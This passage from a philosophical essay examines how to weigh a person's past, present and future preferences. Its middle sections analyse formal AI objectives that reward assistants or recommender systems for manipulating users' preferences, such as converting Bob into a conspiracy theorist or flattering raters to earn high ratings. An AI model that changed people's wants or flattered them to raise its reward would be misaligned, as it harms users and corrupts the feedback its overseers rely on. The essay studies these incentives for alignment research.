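In both rows, the life you are not leading has the higher number. Bykvist proposes comparing only the numbers on the diagonal, which show how you would feel about each life while leading it. You would mildly dislike being married (−2) and would quite like being unmarried (6), so on this view the unmarried life is better for you. Your unmarried self would rate marriage even higher (8), but that rating doesn't count because that self would never be married.

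To defend this, he imagines someone who would rate both of two lives at −20 if she led the first and both at 20 if she led the second. She would be indifferent between them whichever she led, so judging by those preferences alone makes the lives equally good. Adding up her ratings of each life also gives a tie, at −20 + 20 = 0. But she would hate living the first life and love living the second. The example is persuasive, and only comparing the diagonal numbers (her rating of each life if she led it) gives the right result, that the second life is better.

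Bykvist's answer can favour a life that a person would rank lower whichever life she led. Suppose she would rate two lives at 0 and −2 if she led the first, and at 8 and 6 if she led the second. She would prefer the first life in either case, but Bykvist compares the rating she would give each life while leading it, which favours the second by 6 to 0. He accepts this result. He also assumes that her attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, so his theory does not cover conflicts between present and future attitudes. If we extended it to Aneri's case anyway, it would imply that she should join the police.

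### An average of past, present and future selves

Pettigrew wants to give some weight to what we value now without trapping us in it. He treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. Whichever self is in charge should choose on behalf of the group, using a weighted average of the members' utilities:

U(o) = w₁ × U₁(o) + w₂ × U₂(o) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(o)

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions of the selves, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1. The present self then calculates expected utility using her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

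Suppose option A is worth 10 to your present self and 2 to your later self, while option B is worth 4 and 7. With equal weights, A scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and B scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5, so A is the better choice. A fairly small change in the weights reverses this. If the present self has a weight of 0.4 and the later self 0.6, A scores 4 + 1.2 = 5.2 and B scores 1.6 + 4.2 = 5.8, so B is the better choice.

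Future selves get some weight because the decision affects them. The case for past selves is less obvious, since nothing we do now can change how their lives felt. In the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew suggests that we may owe them something if their sacrifices put us where we are. Suppose Blandine can afford to study physics only because she lived cheaply for years to save for a career in music. If friends then invite her to join a band, her former self would have some claim on her decision. This claim seems modest, because we can be grateful to people without letting them choose our careers. On this reasoning, the Russian's younger self would have little claim on the older man, who inherited his land rather than gaining it through any sacrifice by the young socialist.

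The average also covers selves who exist only if we make a certain choice. In Pettigrew's version, the score for adopting a child includes the utility that the resulting parent would assign to adopting. The score for staying childless leaves out the parent's opinion of childless life, because that parent doesn't exist in that outcome. Suppose a woman now rates adopting at 4 and not adopting at 6. As a parent she would rate adopting at 9, and if she doesn't adopt, her preferences will stay as they are. With equal weights, adopting scores (4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6.5, against (6 + 6) ÷ 2 = 6 for staying childless. If her present self has a weight of 0.7, adopting scores 2.8 + 2.7 = 5.5, and she should not adopt. If each outcome were rated only by the self who would live it, the scores would be 9 and 6, favouring adoption however strongly she objected now. Averaging still lets an option score higher by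 turning her into someone who is easily pleased, which is a particular worry if someone else, or a machine, chooses for her.

### Putting two selves on one scale

In the example of options A and B, we assumed that a 7 from your later self means as much as a 7 from your present self. Utility theory does not support this. A utility function represents one person's preferences at one time, and it still represents the same preferences if we multiply all its numbers by a positive constant or add a constant to them, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures.

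So we may double all your later self's numbers, which makes option A worth 4 to that self and B worth 14. With equal weights, A now scores (10 + 4) ÷ 2 = 7 and B scores (4 + 14) ÷ 2 = 9. Option B now wins, although neither the preferences nor the weights have changed. Until we know how the two scales compare, we can't use the weights to decide what to do.

Pettigrew considers several ways of setting the scales. One is to give each self's best outcome a 1 and its worst a 0. If A and B are the only outcomes, your present self gives them 1 and 0, your later self gives them 0 and 1, and equal weights produce a tie. This rule treats the selves alike even if one cares desperately and the other hardly at all. Another approach is to find a pair of outcomes whose difference matters equally to both selves and use that difference as a common unit. Suppose avoiding a bad headache matters as much to you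 later as it does now. If it is worth 2 units on your present self's scale and 1 on your later self's original scale, we should double the later numbers, and B wins. If it is worth 1 unit on both, we should leave the later numbers unchanged, and A wins.

This seems the more promising method, but it assumes that headaches matter equally to both selves, and we cannot prove this from their choices alone. Bykvist's theory needs similar comparisons whenever a person would favour both of two lives. He points out that we make them all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Economists have the same difficulty when adding up different people's utilities. Memory may help within a single life, since people can recall how much they once wanted something, but a convert may remember former enthusiasms unfairly.

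### Can anyone choose this way?

Paul's argument is a problem for Pettigrew's proposal, because you cannot average a future self's utilities if you do not know them. Pettigrew replies that we can treat our future utilities as one more thing we are uncertain about. If you think there is a 60 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth 9 to you and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth 2, you can use the expected value, 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2. You can base the percentages on what other parents report.

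Paul objects that this makes the choice inauthentic, because someone who decides whether to have a child by consulting statistics about strangers has set aside her own view of her life. But other people's experience can inform her view without replacing it, and she still decides how much weight her future self should get. The philosopher Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion differently, arguing that we should act on what we know, and that probabilities based on such evidence may not amount to knowledge, even if they are reasonable. Pettigrew answers that this abandons what was distinctive about Paul's problem and also fails as an independent objection. A strict demand for knowledge does seem hard to follow, since not having a child is also a choice, and we may know just as little about its consequences.

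Arif Ahmed objects that if we follow Parfit and give less weight to selves with whom we are less connected, someone may be able to exploit us. Suppose you give a weight of 1 to yourself now, 0.6 to yourself in twenty years and 0.5 to yourself in forty. (For simplicity, these weights do not add up to 1.) Today you prefer a benefit of 14 in forty years, worth 7 to you, to a benefit of 10 in twenty years, worth 6, so you would pay a small fee to exchange the 10 for the 14. Twenty years later, the benefit of 10 is immediate and worth 10, while the benefit of 14 is still twenty years away and worth 14 × 0.6 = 8.4, so you would pay another fee to swap back. You would then have the benefit you started with, but would have paid two fees. Weights that fell by the same proportion in every period would prevent this, but psychological connections may not weaken so regularly.

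Pettigrew replies that being exploitable does not make you irrational. This seems right, at least for people whose values change. Even if Fernando gave all his selves equal weight in his own deliberations, a clever dealer could exploit him if he followed his current wishes when they met. The dealer could sell him the binding commitment now and charge him for a release when he retires. If losing money this way proved that you were irrational, it would often be irrational to change your mind.

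Susanne Burri objects that the theory gives too little guidance. In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), she notes that rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, so Fernando can justify either decision by choosing suitable weights. Pettigrew recognises this and adds advice about which weights are reasonable. He says we should usually give more weight to selves who resemble our present one, because this helps us stay true to our values. On this basis, Fernando should commit to the donation.

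Burri then imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that when she retires she will want to give that money to charity. By the same advice, she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably argue that Fernanda's later values deserve more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since he does not claim to have listed every consideration relevant to the weights. But Fernanda would then have to decide which of her values were better before she could calculate the average.

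## What happens when each answer is given to a machine as its objective?

Fernanda can decide as she goes along how much weight her later self deserves, but the designers of an AI assistant have to decide beforehand because the training method needs a formula. The assistant's actions may also determine which of the user's possible selves judges the result. Carroll and colleagues, who supplied the example of Alice, built a mathematical model of this situation and compared eight formulas in it. None did well in all of their small examples. Some rewarded the machine for changing people in ways they might not want, and others left it able to do almost nothing.

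### A reward function for each state of mind

In standard reinforcement learning, one function R scores every step. In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the scores can depend on the person's state of mind. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action, not on how the situation arose.) The model has five parts:

- states of the outside world, written s
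- states of mind the person could be in, written θ
- actions the machine can take, written a
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next s and θ, given the present s, θ and a
- a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each state of mind, which score a step as the person would score it in that state of mind

θ covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods. A change in θ may therefore be only a derived change of preference, like no longer wanting a lottery ticket after learning that it lost. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods of learning from human feedback cannot reliably separate wants from beliefs and passing moods.

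Each R_θ can also score steps that happen while the person is in a different state of mind. For example, the preferences Alice has this morning can be used to rate what the assistant does for her tonight, and she may rate it differently by then.

Even if a designer treats θ as one more fact about the world and uses a single reward function that takes it into account, they still have to choose whose view the function uses at each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen a way to score whole histories, an ordinary decision process can represent it by recording the full history and giving the whole score as a reward at the end. So the designer can express any of the answers in standard mathematics, but needs some other basis for choosing between them.

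### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state of mind, which is also where he starts. He would score the system's actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural view | 10 | −100 |
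| Bob's view as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The best policy by his natural view is never to show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but the best policy by his other view is always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

They define a policy as influencing Bob if it changes the probabilities of the courses his states of mind could take, compared with a system that always does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences him. This definition includes side effects that nobody intended. It also requires specifying what doing nothing would be, which is hard to do for a news feed that always has to show something.

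Now suppose the designers add up the scores Bob would give at each moment. Over n steps, the two constant policies earn

never showing the theories: 10n
always showing them: −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100n − 200

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Over three, converting him scores 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, and the gap keeps growing with each further step. A system that plans more than two steps ahead therefore scores best by turning Bob into someone he would hate to be. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have a similar objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

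A defender of this objective could say that if the numbers are right, Bob has one bad moment followed by a long and satisfied life, so converting him is good for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add scores over time and compare them between selves. Pettigrew had the same difficulty putting two selves on one scale. Perhaps the natural Bob should have given conversion a far lower score, to reflect all the years of believing nonsense. But then the converted Bob could raise his own scores to match, and neither would have a reason to stop. Someone who believes there are facts about how much each outcome matters to Bob can reject this escalation, but would still have to show that the scores a machine learns from feedback measure those facts.

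A machine that maximizes the sum of a person's momentary scores can even override a preference that the person has in every state of mind. Suppose someone now gives inaction a 5 and influence a 0, but after being influenced would give them 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction in both states. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Bykvist accepted a result like this when comparing whole lives. Carroll and colleagues think a machine should respect what the person consistently prefers. These positions may be compatible, because a life can be better for someone even if an assistant isn't entitled to bring it about.

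### Eight objectives

The formulas differ in whose view scores each step. "ParetoUD" is short for Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability.

| Objective | Formula in words | Intuition | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Score each step by the person's view at that step, and add the scores | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It rewards turning people into high scorers, as with Bob |
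| Final reward | Score every step by the view the person has at the end | People judge best in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | Score every step by the view the person has at the start | Changing people's views gains nothing if the new views don't count | It can stop people from changing their minds, or push them away from their first view |
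| Natural-shifts reward | Score each step by the views the person might have had by then without the system, weighted by their probabilities | People should be able to develop without being steered | It gives up on helping people develop better than they would alone, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise real-time reward using only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | This excludes influence completely | It excludes good influence too, and often permits little besides inaction |
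| Myopic reward | Score only the next step, by the person's current view | A system that ignores the future can't profit from changing it | Some influence pays at once, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Score every step by one view that the designers consider correct | Some states of mind are better judges than others | Someone has to choose the view, and pursuing it can push the person away from it |
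| ParetoUD | Keep the policies that every possible view rates at least as high as inaction, then pick one that no other improves on for one view without being worse for another | No version of the person should be worse off because the system exists | Where views conflict sharply, only inaction may qualify |

Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers, the ratings reflect what people think after reading, as in the final-reward objective. A chatbot can then score well by flattering its raters or hiding information from them. If developers learn a user's reward function once and then train a system on it for long conversations, they come close to the initial-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns from a user who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot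 would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Updating the reward function from time to time may not solve this. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, the best policy by those wants is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers by chance. When the system later updates its reward function, he would ask for more of the same. These comparisons with real systems depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that a system can work out a user's state of mind from past interactions. They show what the training would reward, but a given product may not have found the strategies that earn it.

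The view that takes priority could be the one a calmer or better-informed version of the person would hold. One such proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to allow some influence. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook, and teaching after becoming a teacher. But every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD permits the assistant to encourage either career and excludes inaction. It needs no common scale for the different selves, because each self only compares policies by its own scores. It also leaves the choice of career to an arbitrary tie-break, although that choice will determine which Taylor exists afterwards.

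ParetoUD permits only inaction in Bob's case, but in another example it may not be cautious enough. A man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than his target. An assistant can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. His original self scores this at 0, up from −1, but his anxious self scores it at −5. ParetoUD still selects this policy, because each version of the man would rather drink two units than one. Carroll and colleagues mark the policy as hard to assess. None of the man's versions compares being anxious with being calm, because the reward functions can't directly score a change from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues recognise this as a limitation of their model, since it lets a policy count as "unambiguously desirable" even though it works by frightening someone.

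### The reluctant poet

Initial reward looks safe because a system gains nothing by changing a person's views if the new views will never count. Carroll and colleagues test this idea with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he was a poet, he would hate it and score each step at −10.

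Every step of a poet's life scores well by Derek's initial view, so the best policy is to get him writing and keep him writing. In doing so, the assistant turns him into someone who rejects the ambition it is serving. This change in his views doesn't affect the assistant's score, so the objective gives it no reason to avoid the change. The best policy would stay the same if we replaced −10 with any lower number.

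Natural-shifts reward fails in the same way, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone. Under final reward, the system encourages him until just before the end and then stops, so that he returns to his old view in time to approve of his years as a poet. Under real-time reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the system leaves him alone.

Carroll and colleagues count encouraging Derek as a mistake, though they invite readers to disagree with such verdicts, and someone who thinks achievement can matter more than happiness might well do so. Either way, the example shows that a system judged only by people's original preferences can still have an incentive to change those people.

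### How far ahead should the machine plan?

Bob was safe as long as the system planned only two steps ahead. A short planning horizon makes a system less likely to change people, for two reasons. It can't learn a strategy that takes longer to carry out than its horizon, and it has less time to make up for the reward it loses at first by changing someone.

But a system with a short horizon also ignores the later harms of its influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust the site afterwards, so a system that considers only the next click is rewarded for showing it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could reward a system for building addictive habits, which take time to form.

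Influence may therefore score higher than inaction only at horizons that are neither very short nor very long. In one example, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence earns −10 twice, then 9, with each later reward 1 point lower than the last. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points and inaction earns 5. Influence leads from six steps (10 to 6) through 15 (19 to 15), then falls behind at 16 (15 to 16). A designer who tested this system with horizons of 5 and 20 steps would see no problem at either.

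Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about real-time reward. It covers cases with two states of mind and no element of chance, in which the system can move the person from one state to the other but never back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than any it could earn without it, then beyond some horizon, every best policy changes the person. This is because the change takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain keeps accumulating. For example, if changing someone loses 500 points and then brings in 1 extra point per step, the system makes up the loss after 500 steps.

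Bob's case doesn't strictly meet these conditions, because he recovers when left alone, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with doing nothing, converting him scores 110 points lower at the first step and 90 points higher at every later step. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular system plans far enough ahead for influence to raise its total score.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site recommends the video it predicts will lead to the longest session, and keeps retraining its predictions on the results. Although each recommendation looks like a one-step choice, Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session.

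### The same numbers, another story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energise her, or do nothing, which would leave her tired. While she is tired, she rates nudging at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates nudging at 100 and being left alone at −100, and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it.

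The numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's, so any objective that uses only these must treat Bob and Diana alike. If you think the system should leave Bob alone but the trainer should nudge Diana, no such objective can give you both answers. Some people would leave Diana alone too, since she has said she doesn't want to be bothered, but they would presumably want a reason to do with her and not just her scores.

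A fuller model could record what makes the cases different, which is that Bob's new view rests on false claims while Diana's comes from feeling better after exercise. Carroll and colleagues agree that one could design suitable objectives for simple cases like these. But they doubt that anyone could identify every relevant difference in an open-ended setting such as social media, or get people to express all of them as rewards. Their argument doesn't rule out a formal model that separates manipulation from education. But whoever builds one would have to decide which differences make influence legitimate, because the scores alone don't determine this.

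### Adding beliefs and limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the model in this direction. They track a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They also separate what a system does from how it presents information and options. The system tries to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

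1. It keeps conflict between the layers of preference below a set limit.
2. The person, looking back at the end, does not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
3. The person's preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
4. Factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences do not grow, on average.
5. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it gives more weight to keeping their options open.

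If the conspiracy theories are false, the constraint on factual errors distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because converting Bob would make his beliefs less accurate and nudging Diana would not necessarily have that effect. The constraint on regret is weaker because Bob, once converted, would approve of the change. Final reward has the same flaw, and the other constraints have to make up for it.

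The limit on influence can also miss changes that average out. Kanwal and Tran compare the average preferences that a policy produces with the average under the baseline. Suppose political views lie on a scale from −1 to 1 and a user would have stayed at 0 under the baseline. A policy equally likely to move the user to either extreme produces an average of 0, so it would pass. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the probability of each possible outcome.

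Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for making alignment trivial, because inaction always passes its test of desirability. This overstates the problem, since in Taylor's case ParetoUD rejects inaction in favour of something every self prefers. But a real person could come to hold very many views, and at least one of them will probably object to almost anything an assistant does. Kanwal and Tran's own baseline can be something other than inaction, such as what a human tutor would have done. They acknowledge that a comparison with no intervention is not enough when the person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. They leave the baseline and the numerical limits for others to choose, and these choices will often determine what the system may do.

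### Learning the scores, and assuming influence away

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers already know every reward function and how the person moves between them. In practice, designers have to learn this from people's answers, and asking can affect the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which rewording a question changed the preferences people reported. The researchers wanted the answers to fit the learning method's assumptions, which may make the learned rewards more accurate. But what people report can change without a change in what they want, and it is hard to distinguish the two cases from the reports alone.

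Other researchers allow preferences to change but assume that the assistant can't influence them. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), an assistant and a human play a game over many rounds and receive the same reward in each. The human's preference may differ from round to round, and the assistant observes only the human's actions. But the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant can't alter it. Real-time reward is then much easier to defend, because the assistant can't increase its reward by making the human easier to please. Results proved under this assumption may suit an assistant that helps with occasional, unrelated tasks, but they don't cover Bob's case.

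### When a whole population has assistants

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate what might happen if everyone had a personal assistant that learned their values. Each person's values are a point in a many-dimensional space. Another point represents the values that would currently serve the person best, and it moves as conditions change. People gradually learn to move towards it, while their assistants pull them back towards a record of their past values.

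For one person, and conditions that change at a steady speed v, the person's values end up lagging behind the best ones by

v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its record, and w is how fast the person learns from experience. With the simulations' default values (v = 0.002, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 0.04 with no pull, 0.08 at the default pull of 0.1, and 0.24 at a pull of 0.5. The distance between the person's values and the assistant's record is only v ÷ λ = 0.02, however strong the pull. People in the model decide whether to use an assistant by how well it matches them, so they keep using one that is holding them back. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

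The effect can also spread to institutions. If institutions adapt to people's values as fast as people learn, conditions in the model change at half the speed they otherwise would, even when assistants exert no pull. At the default pull, they change at a third of that speed.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that in the one-person model, a stronger pull always increases the total error. They connect this with Pettigrew's weighted average, since an assistant that learns only from the past gives no weight to future selves. But the result nearly follows from the model's assumptions that there is a best set of values and that people left alone will learn their way towards it. If a society were becoming crueller, loyalty to older and kinder values would count as an error in the same equations. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting social change is sometimes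 morally necessary.

They propose that an assistant should weaken its pull when a person's values are far from the best ones. To do this, it would need to know which values are best, which brings back the problem of choosing a privileged view. Faster updating avoids this requirement. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 at the default pull cuts the lag from 0.08 to 0.048. But an assistant that updated this quickly would also adopt Bob's new values soon after he became a conspiracy theorist.

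## When is it legitimate to change what someone wants?

Bob and Diana had the same scores in Carroll and colleagues' model. If it is wrong to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist but right to nudge Diana off her couch, the difference must be in how their wants change or in what they come to want. Philosophers disagree about which matters, and they often start with cases where circumstances changed what people wanted without anyone intending it.

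### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, finds he can't reach them, and decides they are too green. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), the political theorist Jon Elster took the fox as his model of an adaptive preference, which is a preference shaped by a person's view of what is available. Elster thought such preferences were a problem for utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well people's wants are satisfied. If someone fences off the vineyard, such a utilitarian will conclude that the fox has lost nothing, because he doesn't want the grapes. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his not wanting them can hardly justify the fence.

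Elster did not object to every adjustment of this kind. Someone who knows that the grapes are out of reach can set out to enjoy blackberries instead, which he calls character planning. The fox changed his view of the grapes without intending to. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy (roughly, deciding for yourself how to live) but thinks he did not properly explain why. Colburn argues that they involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he admitted that he thought so because he couldn't reach them, but the person who came to like blackberries can know why she likes them and still like them.

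Colburn also discusses someone who fails to change his own tastes and hires an expert to do it by methods he won't notice. This can still be character planning, even though the methods are covert, because he knowingly decided to use them. Alice could similarly ask her assistant to get her to like vegetables without telling her how.

On these accounts, the problem is how a preference arose. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), thinks we also have to look at what the preference is for. Children who want to fly like birds drop the idea when they find they can't, and are probably better off. Nussbaum contrasts them with women in India who put up with violent husbands, or with lower pay than men, because they take this to be a woman's lot. Some of these women never wanted anything better, unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes first. Nussbaum thinks adaptation is a problem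 when it leads people to accept the lack of something on her list of things everyone should be able to have or do, which includes being healthy and being safe from violence.

Serene Khader combines the two approaches in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She is concerned with preferences that are bad for a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were also bad for it, and would probably change if the person examined them and lived in better conditions. She resists the idea that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may have worked out, correctly, that this is the safest way to keep her family's support. If so, giving her better options would help her more than correcting her reasoning.

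Suppose a climber loses the use of her legs and, without noticing why, comes to find mountains dull and chess absorbing. Colburn would object to this change because it happened covertly, while Nussbaum and Khader need not. Now suppose a woman deliberately trains herself not to mind being beaten. This change isn't covert, so Colburn can say only that something else may be wrong with her situation, whereas Nussbaum can say what is wrong. Nussbaum's approach seems to do better in both cases, but it depends on a list of what is good for people, which someone has to defend.

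*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates these from the rest. The climber would probably stand by her love of chess even after learning where it came from, whereas the fox would be embarrassed. But a woman who believes she has to live with violence may also stand by that belief.

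An assistant that learns what people want will also learn their adaptive preferences. If a user who could never afford to travel says she has no interest in it, an assistant that believes her will not mention a cheap fare. Mentioning it once would barely inconvenience her and would let her find out whether she really has no interest in travel.

### A music course and a secret campaign

Someone may also set out to change what a person wants. Mina likes only pop songs, but she suspects her friends hear something in string quartets that she can't. She signs up for a course, where the teacher plays recordings every week, points out how themes return and change, and sets an exam. A year later she prefers quartets to pop songs.

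In the other case, from Pettigrew, a man is firmly against adopting a child because he values his friends and his work for a disability club. His government wants him to adopt and uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees. Within months he loves the child more than anything. When he learns what the government did, he says he is happy about it.

Nearly everyone would approve of Mina's course and object to the government's campaign. A criterion of legitimate change should permit the first and rule out the second, preferably without ruling out the ordinary ways people grow up.

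### Endorsing a want, and accepting its history

Harry Frankfurt based his 1971 account of free will on higher-order preferences, such as an addict's wish that his craving did not move him. Following him, we might say that a change is legitimate if the person, on reflection, wants to be moved by the new desire. Mina passes this test, but unfortunately so does the adoptive father, who is wholeheartedly glad to love his child. Frankfurt thought that if you identify with a desire, it doesn't matter how you came to have it. That may be a defensible account of what makes a desire your own, but it is a poor guide for judging influence, because a thorough manipulator would change what you endorse as well as what you want.

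Pettigrew also asks when the person has to endorse the desire. If they have to endorse it while they have it, an addict may count as autonomous during a craving. If they have to endorse it beforehand, the criterion rightly rules out the government's campaign, but it also rules out the love of any parent who didn't previously endorse becoming so devoted to a child. Mina would pass this second test because she hoped to change, but a classmate whose parents forced her to take the course would fail, even if she ended up loving quartets just as much.

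John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) focuses on how a desire develops. On his view, you are autonomous with respect to a desire if you did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if you had paid attention. Your reflection on that development must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and impairing influences. Mina could follow how her taste was changing and welcomed it, whereas the man would have resisted the subliminal messages if he had known about them.

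Christman's criterion gets both cases right if we consult the father as he was during the campaign. In later work, Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire when looking back at its history, and the father might not. But the earlier self isn't always the better judge. Mina's classmate resisted the whole way, as many children do when learning to read. A defender could reply that small children aren't yet autonomous, and that what matters is whether their education leaves them able to question it later. This seems right to me, but it replaces a test of how a desire arose with a test of what the person can do afterwards.

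### Better off as judged by themselves

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or making any much harder to choose. A cafeteria can nudge people towards healthy food by listing it first, because people tend to pick what they see first. In their book *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

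Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates three kinds of case. Some people already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them reach it. Some have a self-control problem, which the nudge helps them overcome. Others would be content with whatever they were nudged into, or would form their preference as a result of the nudge, so asking whether they are better off by their own judgment doesn't give a single answer. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose default health plan is the cheap, less comprehensive Bronze plan, which she prefers and doesn't want to switch from. In a parallel world where her default is the expensive Gold plan, she prefers that one.

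A nudge doesn't pass the test just because the person is satisfied afterwards. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) explains that we imagine asking the person after the nudge, when they have all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think, and no biases or temptations. We therefore have to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose a nudge would get you to raise your monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. You would rather not, because you care much less about your retired self than about yourself now. If that attitude is irrational, the imagined you won't have it and will be glad of the nudge, but if it is just one of your preferences, the imagined you may still have it and object. Some people would also rather choose badly by themselves than well under someone's influence, so Pettigrew adds that we should ask whether you are glad to have been nudged, and not only whether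 you are glad of the choice.

Even so, the government's campaign passes the test, because the father has all the facts and is happy with what happened. L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised this problem in 2019. Someone may approve of a nudge that changed their values only because it changed them. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein also argue that the test gives no definite answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy whichever option they chose. They think facts about welfare might settle some of these cases, although the lives may be hard to compare.

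We could instead require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. This would protect the man who doesn't want to adopt, but Pettigrew uses the example of a second parent to show that it isn't enough. The numbers below are how much each person values each life. Anyone who stays child-free keeps the values they had before.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
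| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge to adopt would pass. But the nudge would move them from a life they would value at 120 to one they would value at 12.

Pettigrew's own test also looks at both times, but consults the weighted average of a person's past, present and future selves that he recommends for choosing on one's own behalf. A nudge is legitimate only if the average favours it before and after. Suppose the present self gets three quarters of the weight. Before adopting, the unhappy parent's average for parenthood is

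¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99,

which is less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails. The happy parent's average is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 before adopting and ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 8 = 98 afterwards. Both are well above 12, so the nudge passes.

Pettigrew accepts that a government may therefore nudge someone who would currently rather not have children into becoming a parent. With these numbers, the nudge fails the test only if the present self has more than about 97 per cent of the weight. The calculation also gives the same result for an honest leaflet and a subliminal campaign, unless the man's values take account of how he became a parent. If his present self rated becoming a parent through trickery at −100, for example, the average would be −75 + 32 = −43, and the campaign would fail the test. The result would then depend on how much he minds being tricked, and on weights that a government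 would have to infer from what people say and do. Pettigrew recognises that many people have never settled on any weights.

### Learning to value something

Another approach is to consider whether the change responded to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a similar idea to explain when people are responsible for their actions. If the quartets on Mina's course had been dull, she would probably have lost interest. The government's messages could have worked just as well on a man for whom parenthood would be a disaster. Once he has adopted, though, his love is a response to the child. So we can say both that his love is his own and that the government still wronged him, which is more believable than either claim alone.

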